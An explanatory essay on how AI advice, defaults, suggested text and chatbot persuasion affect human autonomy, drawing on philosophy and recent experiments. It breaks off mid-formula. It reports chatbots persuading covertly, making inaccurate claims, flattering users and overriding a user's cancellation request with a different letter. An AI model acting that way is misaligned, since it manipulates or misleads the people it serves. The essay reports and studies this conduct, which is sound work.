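# Human Agency and Algorithmic Decisions: Who Decides When Machines Act for People

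## What agency and autonomy mean, and the stages of a decision

Human agency is the capacity of people to form intentions, act on them and affect what happens. Software now takes part in many of the decisions through which people exercise it. A chatbot suggests questions for a patient to ask the doctor, a scoring model ranks loan applicants, and a language model condenses thousands of replies to a public consultation into a page of themes. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks and acts for a user, may book a flight as well as recommend it. Each time, part of a decision passes from a person to a system or to whoever runs it. Whether the person gains or loses depends on which part she hands over and on what self-government requires, which philosophers have long disputed.

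Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to act on one's desires. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. The term can describe a person as a whole or only in a particular matter, so an addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but not about smoking.

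Delegation means giving another person or a system the task of deciding or acting, as when a traveller lets an AI agent pick and book a hotel. Deference means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own, as when she asks a chatbot for the best hotel and books it without examining the choice. Neither necessarily means giving up her agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), nobody can act without treating her own judgment as authoritative, even if that judgment is only that she should follow someone else's advice. But she may authorise everything she does and still not be in control of it, and the entry compares her to a political leader who holds office but has no real power.

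### Three accounts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses a useful test, the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Nobody forces her, and she seems content. The example carries over to someone who gladly lets an assistant choose her meals, her replies to friends and her next job.

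Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy depends on whether a person endorses her own motives. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to move her to act. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. An addict with no objection to his addiction would meet this condition, as would the Deferential Wife, who identifies wholeheartedly with her deference.

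Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also tied autonomy to identifying with one's motives, but he placed procedural constraints on how that identification comes about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his early work ruled out identification that results from certain kinds of decisive influence by others. Dworkin still allowed that someone could autonomously choose to live under another's command.

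The constraints address a problem with pure endorsement views, which count a person as self-governing even if a hypnotist implanted both a desire and the person's approval of it. These views also face a regress, because if a first-order desire needs a higher-order judgment to make it authentic, something must make that judgment authentic too.

**History.** John Christman looked instead at how a desire came about. According to Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, Christman's 1991 account held that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if he did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had he attended. The lack of resistance must not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. In later work, Christman asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if he learned its history.

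Chosen dependence passes this test if the person would accept how it came about. A user who came to rely on an assistant after comparing its answers with her own would probably pass. Another user may be just as happy today but would be angry to learn that the product's designers had cultivated her habit to sell subscriptions. On Christman's view, her reliance is not autonomous. The philosopher Paul Benson objected that the test misses some deeply absorbed norms. His example is a successful student who feels worthless because she lacks "the right look" and might not have resisted that belief even if she had watched it form.

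Relational theorists hold that people develop and exercise autonomy within social relationships, and some define autonomy partly by a person's outside conditions. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power over the choices that shape her life. On this view, the Deferential Wife is not autonomous, even if her deference is sincere, because she has given up that power.

Joseph Raz reached a related position from liberal political philosophy. According to Burra's *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016), Raz described the autonomous person as part author of his own life, which requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two of Raz's examples show people who make choices all day but are not autonomous because their range of options is inadequate. The Man in the Pit can choose only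 among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive.

These camps disagree partly about paternalism. If theorists hold that choosing subservience can never be autonomous, they reserve the word "autonomous" for lives they approve of and make it easier to override people "for their own good". Marilyn Friedman, who defends a version of the endorsement view, accepts that a woman's preference for a subservient role can be autonomous if it reflects what she most cares about, though less autonomous than the choices of someone who rejects such norms. Critics reply that endorsing a role shows little about autonomy when oppression has thoroughly shaped what a person cares about.

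In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall distinguishes between living autonomously, which means continuing to make one's own decisions, and living a life that one autonomously chose, which could be a life in which somebody else makes the decisions from then on. Wall prefers the first as an account of what makes a life go well, because the second leaves out the value of the autonomy lost later.

Dworkin, Christman and Raz would all deny that reliance on AI is autonomous when someone produced it by manipulation, and only a strict endorsement view would allow it. Nearly everyone accepts reliance that a person took up knowingly and can drop. They disagree about the harder case of a contented user who has handed over so much that she could no longer take it back.

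### Feeling in control and being in control

Two of Wall's examples show that satisfaction with an outcome is poor evidence of control over it. In one, a person deliberates over several options and picks the best, unaware that it was the only one available. He gets what he chose, but once he learns the truth, he judges that his choice lacked something, because deciding otherwise would have made no difference. In the other, a woman has the life she wants but no say over whether she gets it.

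*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, using video diaries and interviews in homes and offices. The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's own life. That feeling persisted after serious failures. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, saying that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80.

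Some participants linked their sense of agency to concrete results, such as better pay or a repaired door, but few felt any more able to influence the labour market, government or the technology itself. Beacock and colleagues, whose study Google funded, distinguish perceived agency from material effects and note that some of the perceived gains may be illusory. The interviews can establish that people feel more capable, but finding out whether they are requires a different kind of evidence.

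### Six stages of a decision

It is more useful to divide a decision into six stages than to treat it as the moment of choosing. The stages are setting the question, gathering evidence, framing the options, choosing, acting, and reviewing. Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven, and a bank officer has the final say.

| Stage | What it settles | The baker's application |
|---|---|---|
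| Setting the question | What the decision is about, and what counts as success | Managers have told the system's developers to predict default within two years. Whether a smaller loan would do is not part of the question. |
| Gathering evidence | Which facts count | The system retrieves credit records and account balances. The baker's new contract to supply two schools has no field on the form. |
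| Framing the options | What the decider can pick, and how each choice looks | The officer's screen offers "decline (recommended)" and "approve", which requires a written justification. |
| Choosing | Which option wins | The officer has six minutes. She reads the score, finds nothing odd in it and declines. |
| Acting | What happens in the world | The system sends the letter and closes the file. |
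| Review | Whether the decision was right, and whether it can change | An appeal produces a fresh score from the same data. The bank counts defaults on loans it made, and never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. |

The officer's signature is genuine and she could have approved the loan, so the bank can truthfully tell the baker that a human being made the decision. But she controlled only one of its six stages, and the information that reached her no longer included the school contract.

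*Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur's essay on government work, argues that earlier decisions set the scope of the final one. Its example is software that labels the themes in replies to a public consultation. Picking out what matters in a reply takes judgment, and several summaries can be correct. Officials then choose policy within the picture those summaries give them. Automating purely mechanical steps, such as putting a report into an email, might take no control from the official who decides later. The essay concedes that a different outcome does not prove a loss of human control, since two human readers would also differ. Evidence of such a loss would have to be a shift in the whole distribution of outcomes.

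Some of the control the officer lost went to other people. Managers chose the two-year default target, and somebody designed the screen. Even before banks had AI, their lending policies and standard forms limited what an officer could do. A scoring system can make such limits more detailed and harder for her to see.

### Formal and real authority

Economists describe positions like the officer's by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). Someone with formal authority may lack real authority because she has too little information. In the paper's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has to spend time and effort to learn which project is best.

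Let *E* be the probability that the superior becomes informed, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

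where *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. An uninformed superior accepts the recommendation because at least one of the available projects is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing, while the recommended one brings her something on average. She is behaving sensibly, given what she knows.

The bank officer can be compared to the superior. If she can properly investigate one file in ten, and the system gives a usable recommendation on nine in ten, its recommendation determines the outcome of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of her files, though she keeps the right to overturn any of them. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, so a bank that raises the officer's caseload changes who decides without changing any rule. Late involvement has the same effect. They observe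 that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.

The model needs some adjustment for software, which has no career to advance and makes no effort in the ordinary sense. For a scoring system, *α* depends on how closely the target that managers and developers chose matches what the officer would want if she knew everything relevant. If they chose the wrong target, *α* can be low even when the system predicts that target accurately.

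### Four roles of AI

The six stages also help to separate four roles that people tend to run together.

- **Advising a person.** The system gathers evidence and frames options, and the person chooses and acts. She may examine the advice or simply defer to it, and experimenters have measured how often people do each.
- **Acting for a person.** An AI agent also chooses and acts, on behalf of a principal, the person whose purposes it is there to serve. She may see the decision only at review, after the money has gone.
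- **Judging a person.** The baker is not anyone's principal in the loan decision. The system works for the bank, and the only stage open to the baker is review. Some philosophers use the word domination for subjection to a power one cannot control, even when its holder uses it kindly.
- **Speaking for a group.** A system combines what many people said into one statement of what they want. Each of them supplied some of the evidence, and possibly none of them framed the result.

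One system can fill more than one role. The bank's software both advises the officer and assesses the baker, so a change that helps the officer, such as a clearer recommendation, may do nothing for the baker.

### The case that delegation extends agency

The best argument for handing over decisions is that nobody has the time and attention to investigate everything. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded superior who keeps formal authority over too many activities and ends up endorsing many poor projects in all of them. If she gives some decisions away outright, she has more time to learn about the rest and gains real authority over them. Similarly, a parent with a job, a sick relative and a tax return may lose control of the decisions she cares about if she formally keeps them all.

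Raz's account supports this, because he values authorship of a life and, as Burra notes, regards some options as too trivial to be necessary for it. A person who no longer compares electricity tariffs has given up very little. Relational theorists add that nobody was ever self-sufficient, because people become capable of governing themselves through parents, teachers and friends. On that view, depending on an assistant is not objectionable in itself.

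Some of the people Beacock and colleagues interviewed describe this. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, said AI "frees up time", which she spends on two-hour lunches with colleagues. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask the clinicians. He now tests their expertise and no longer feels things are out of his control. Participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Those gains are significant if AI gives them help that wealthier or better-connected people already had, but they are also a reason for caution, because someone with no one else to ask would find it hard to stop relying on AI.

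The evidence is thin because it consists of self-reports from committed users, collected between April and July 2025, when most were using chatbots, and AI agents were not yet widespread. Valerie herself worried about becoming too reliant. Travis, an American participant, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. If delegating a task weakens the skill a person would need to take it back, someone who saves time this year may have less control later.

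Wall's treatment of commitments suggests where the line might fall. An ordinary marriage closes off some options but leaves both partners enough to lead their own lives, and much everyday delegation is similar. But people rarely agree to the whole arrangement at once. In benjosaur's example, software first keeps track of a friend's birthday, then drafts the message, and eventually sends it. At each step the user can say that the real decision is in the part she still does herself, so she may end up with an arrangement she would have refused if it had been offered all at once.

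## How rankings, defaults and suggested text shape choices

A person can make every choice herself while other people decide what she sees first, which box is already ticked and which words appear as she types. These are all part of the framing stage of a decision, as was the "decline (recommended)" option on the bank officer's screen. That screen stays the same until somebody redesigns it, but much consumer software changes what users see based on how they each reacted last time.

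### From fixed defaults to hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in 2008. A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose (the "choice architecture") that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Defaults are a common kind, because people tend to keep the option already selected. Thaler and Sunstein also suggested that cafeterias put the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, an arrangement that is the same for every customer.

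Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gave that name to nudges that run on a continuous flow of data. A food delivery app shows how the loop works:

1. The app records what a customer ordered, when she ordered it and which dishes she scrolled past.
2. A model predicts how likely she is to order each dish tonight.
3. The app puts the likeliest or most profitable dishes at the top and preselects the large portion.
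4. She orders, keeps scrolling or closes the app.
5. Her response changes the model's predictions, and so her next screen.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. Google Maps responds to each driver, giving one who misses a turn a new route based on her position and live traffic. The company also receives the driver's data, which it can reuse for other purposes, and trends among all users affect what each of them sees. The two kinds of design also differ in scale, since a hump acts on one or two cars at a time, while Facebook can reach millions of people with a single change.

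*Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. Mills argues that personalisation alone is not enough, citing a scheme that texted high school students about their financial aid applications, with one message for those who had not started and another for those who were partway through. The texts went out only periodically and depended on one fact about each student, whereas a navigation app reacts at once and to many things besides the driver.

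### What a default is worth

Economists often use a logit model for choices like these. A person usually picks the option she values more, but sometimes picks the other. If she values option A at *a* and option B at *b*, and A gets a bonus *d* for being the default, then

*P*(A) = *e*^(*a* + *d*) / (*e*^(*a* + *d*) + *e*^*b*).

If she values A and B equally, she picks each half the time without a default. Making A the default adds a bonus of 1, which raises the probability that she picks A to 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 percent. If she prefers B by 3 units, the same bonus raises the probability of A only from about 5 percent to 12. The numbers are illustrative, but the default has more effect when she is nearly indifferent. A company that can predict who is nearly indifferent therefore knows whose choices a default is most likely to change.

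The model also exposes a weakness in the loop's last step. If analysts see 73 percent of customers choosing A and forget that A was preselected, they will conclude that customers value A 1 unit more than B. That will seem like a good reason to keep A as the default. To find out what people prefer, they would have to vary the default at random.

People's judgments can shift toward an algorithm's predictions. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. Working with the algorithm increased their own bias.

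In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared how much different kinds of promotion affect what shoppers choose. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so chance alone would lead readers to pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. In the table, the bonus is the value of *d* that would give each result if readers otherwise liked all the books equally. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero.

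| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Equivalent bonus *d* | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top places in search results | 22.4% | 0.14 | 2.9% |
| First places in a chatbot's carousel, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 0.38 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 1.84 | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 1.61 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 1.01 | 9.5% |

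Placement in the search results had no reliable effect on the readers, but a chatbot arguing for the sponsored titles did sway them. The label made no statistically significant difference. The placement result counts against the view that ranking is powerful in itself, which Yeung supports by noting that searchers rarely look past the first page or two. It also contrasts with a 2015 report, cited in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein et al., 2022), that biased search results shifted voting preferences by up to 80 percent in some demographic groups. Perhaps keen readers have firmer preferences about books than those participants had about candidates.

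Salvi and colleagues also offered each reader a dollar in place of the book. Readers whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and when they learned which titles had sponsors, the share keeping them fell by only about five percentage points. So the chatbot had not talked most of them into a choice they regretted, though Wall's examples showed that people can be content with an outcome they did not control.

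### When influence becomes manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. They think hiddenness matters because a person who notices an attempt to steer her can take it into account. Yeung similarly objects that many nudges deliberately bypass rational deliberation and so disrespect people, even when the purpose is good.

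Michael Klenk thinks manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be. On this view, a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons she has. Someone who uses a friend's guilt to get a loan would be a manipulator even if the friend could see exactly what was happening.

The covert chatbot is objectionable on both views, at least if it played on readers' weaknesses, but the views differ on the labelled one. A reader who was warned and can see the "Sponsored" tag is not under hidden influence, or at most partly so if she fails to connect the tag with the chatbot's enthusiastic wording. For Klenk the label makes little difference, because the researchers drew the sponsored titles at random, so the instruction to push them had nothing to do with whether they suited the reader.

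Klenk's definition may condemn too much, since indifference of this kind is everywhere in advertising, though Klenk could reply that a practice can be both common and manipulative. The definition is also hard to apply. Outsiders can check for a label, but indifference depends on what a company was trying to achieve, and Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs. Still, the experiment supports Klenk on one point, because if disclosure barely changes what people choose, it is a weak test of whether they are in control.

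Sunstein replies to critics of nudging that some choice architecture is unavoidable. Something has to come first on a menu, and a form needs some rule for blank answers. He is right, so a demand for wholly neutral presentation cannot be met. He does not claim that this excuses every design, and he has also argued against manipulation.

The book experiment suggests the limits of the reply that some arrangement of options is unavoidable. Some title had to come first in the carousel, and when sponsored books did, people chose them 26.8 percent of the time. Telling the chatbot to argue for those books was optional, and it raised the figure to 61.2 percent. Adapting a list to each customer's reactions is optional too. It may also make the list harder to avoid. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, while Mills counts avoiding and understanding a hypernudge among the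 burdens it can place on people. Someone can untick a fixed default and be done with it, but in a feedback loop, turning down one suggestion helps determine the next.

### Suggested text

Text suggested by a writing assistant can act as a default for what people write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side or the other. Writers with a favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

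The assistant also shifted participants' opinions, though less than it shifted their writing. In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, against 35 percent of the unaided group. The shift in both directions was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Laziness does not fully explain the results, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect on the text remained among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

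Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, so they can show that the groups differed but not which people changed their minds. They also deliberately made the bias strong, and an ordinary commercial assistant may be less biased. But a model can be biased without anyone intending it. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, and it is hard to call it manipulation under any definition that requires a manipulator.

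In March 2026, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and a team published two follow-up experiments on more than 2,500 people, covering more contentious issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. The team warned participants about the bias, before or after the task, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

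If people's views shift even when they reject every suggestion, being able to accept or reject text gives them less control than it seems to. One explanation, from Requarth (2026) in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, is that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has changed. A scientist may reject each of a chatbot's comments on her grant proposal and still end up thinking about different questions. Requarth doubts that expertise helps much, citing estate agents who anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, though the agents mostly denied it. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field.

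A suggested text can also replace the decision it is meant to carry out. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants whose accumulated picture of a user overrides her latest request. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, including 11 who said their final intention was still to cancel. Others may have decided that suspension was better, or just gone along with the text. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked. Open resistance was presumably more annoying, but it left people in better control.

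### Persuasion by chatbot

Personal data matter less in political persuasion than the idea of a hypernudge might suggest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the average shift relative to a control group was 9.4 points. Telling the model about the user's views, and in some versions her age, politics and other characteristics, added only 0.43 points.

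The researchers also built part of the feedback loop. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a user's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points for two open-source models, but only about 0.6 for more advanced commercial ones. Learning about people in general could therefore help such a system more than knowing about the person in the conversation. But a few facts from a survey are a poor substitute for the months of behavioural data Yeung had in mind, so the result does not rule out more effective tailoring.

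The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which seems to respect people's reasons, but it made the models' claims less accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

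AI's main advantage in persuasion appears to be how much it can say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The proportion of false claims they read had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

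The user can read every argument the chatbot makes, so its influence is not hidden in the way a preselected box is. This makes it hard to call manipulation on the first definition, unless she does not know that the chatbot is arguing for one side. On Klenk's view, much depends on whoever writes the chatbot's instructions. A campaign that chooses a prompt because it changes people's opinions, and does not care that a third of the claims are wrong, looks indifferent in Klenk's sense even though it persuades by giving reasons.

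The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were volunteers in paid studies who spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation, and few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. But many talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and repeated conversations could matter more than a single one.

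### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some voters seek advice from chatbots. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper counted 4,700 posts in a month in which users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about the election. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* describes one voter who suspected that his chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy, so he told it to advise him as a neutral third party.

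That instruction would not have revealed the pattern that Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found in the same election. They gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and asked them to recommend one of 11 parties for each profile. Profiles varied by sex, region, type of area and stance on one of 12 issues, while a control group had no stance. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of a recommendation for the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other parties held equally left-leaning positions on that issue. When profiles included no stance, the models showed no uniform lean to the left, and two of them refused more than half of the requests to name a party.

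Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party runs an open website with its own newspaper, which some models classified as independent news, while major Japanese news organisations block AI crawlers. If this explanation is right, publishers protecting their copyright unintentionally helped shape the models' voting advice.

The explanation is plausible, but the citations do not fully fit it. The two versions of Grok produced the largest effects, yet they cited national newspapers more than party sites. Miyazaki and Hall say that the citation patterns do not explain why the models differed. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same model different sets of sources and comparing its recommendations.

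Other chatbots have also steered voters toward a few parties. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice after popular ones vastly over-recommended two of 15 parties. Older voting advice websites, which match people to parties through a questionnaire, are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes work on the Swiss platform Smartvote in which small changes to the questions, the weights or the measure of similarity substantially altered the recommendations. Sunstein's point applies here because any such tool has to leave some issues out. But its makers can give voters something to check. For *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini match German survey respondents to parties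 on three issues and told it to write one party name "and nothing else". A voter who received only that name could not tell which issue had decided the match.

Miyazaki and Hall used no real voters, so their results describe the advice but don't show whether it changes votes. Slanted advice can change a vote only if the voter is willing to follow it. In a 2025 study, Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi concluded that voting advice chatbots "inform but seldom sway" young voters without a party.

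## Why people follow AI advice

For decades, research on advice mostly found that people take too little of it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites older work in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, though averaging the two views would have made them more accurate. Early studies of algorithms had similar results. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who watched a forecasting model make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

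Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". People in their experiments gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the model fail and Logg's generally had not.

Some people still underuse good tools. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment that gave radiologists predictions from a diagnostic tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists. On average, they did no better with the tool than without it, and they often overrode its confident predictions.

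Chatbot users have fewer chances to see the failures that put off Dietvorst's participants. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take. The machine's owner soon stops believing the display because she can check it against the clock. A chatbot's user seldom checks, and a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Lack and colleagues also argue that the "reasoning" steps many models display make the models look like authorities worth deferring to, even though the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They ran no experiment on this, but if they are right, older findings about forecasting models may be a poor guide to chatbots.

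### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave looked for it using puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

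In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. A hidden prompt made it give, at random, either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

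People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

The 80 percent figure overstates how much people surrendered. Many participants would have reached the same wrong answers by themselves, since people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop below the unaided group is better evidence, because it means the chatbot led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. But even that drop can't show how much people thought, since someone who carefully read a misleading explanation and believed it would look the same in the data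 as someone who copied the answer at once.

Access to the chatbot also helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access were correct about 51 percent of the time, averaged across the two conditions, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. If people kept behaving the same way, the chatbot would have to be right less than about 36 percent of the time for access to lower their overall accuracy.

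Of the other two experiments, one added time pressure, and the other paid participants for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. This brought the total to 1,372 participants. Nave told Wharton Executive Education, for *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that a good system helps people when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong. Payment and feedback brought people closer to that by leading them to override more of the bad advice, but a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who scored higher on reasoning tests or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

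### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Unlike Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people would decline to answer. Their five experiments, published in July 2026, had 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose these details because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

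In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could ask the AI. In a replication with pre-recorded AI answers, the rate fell from 44 percent to 3 percent. Across the experiments without payment, people with AI were right 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

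Marcoccia and colleagues say that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and anyone used to a better chatbot had some reason to expect a right answer, since several leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The experiments do show that once an answer was available, participants did not treat their own ignorance as a reason to hold back. No one has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with an AI that was usually right, though it would matter less if they did.

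Money made participants rely on AI somewhat less. In the third study, Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten for each wrong one, and reminded participants of this before every question. Those with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 out of six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8 percent of the time instead of 2. People without AI declined 41 percent of the time under the same rule. So participants had some doubts about the AI, and small rewards made them act on those doubts a little more often. The pattern was much the same in a further study in which the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines.

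### When following advice is justified

Following AI without checking each answer can be perfectly reasonable. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. It helps to separate three things that a tax adviser might do with a program:

- **Offloading.** She has it add up a column of expenses. She decided what to add and why, and her own reasoning stays in charge, as when someone uses a calculator.
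- **Justified reliance.** She accepts its view that an expense is deductible because she has compared its answers on similar expenses with official rulings and found them nearly always right.
- **Surrender.** She accepts the same view because it is on the screen and sounds right.

If a tax program correctly says that an expense is deductible, an adviser who regularly compares its answers with the rulings and one who accepts them without checking will both prepare a correct return. But if an update makes the program worse, only the adviser who keeps comparing is likely to notice.

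Checking an AI's answers can also introduce errors. Suppose an AI answers 100 factual questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks them all and corrects five of the ten wrong answers, but she also changes nine right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 86 right answers, four fewer than if she had changed nothing.

More generally, let *p* be the proportion of answers the AI gets right, *c* the proportion of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the proportion of its correct answers that she spoils. The accuracy after her review is

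*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

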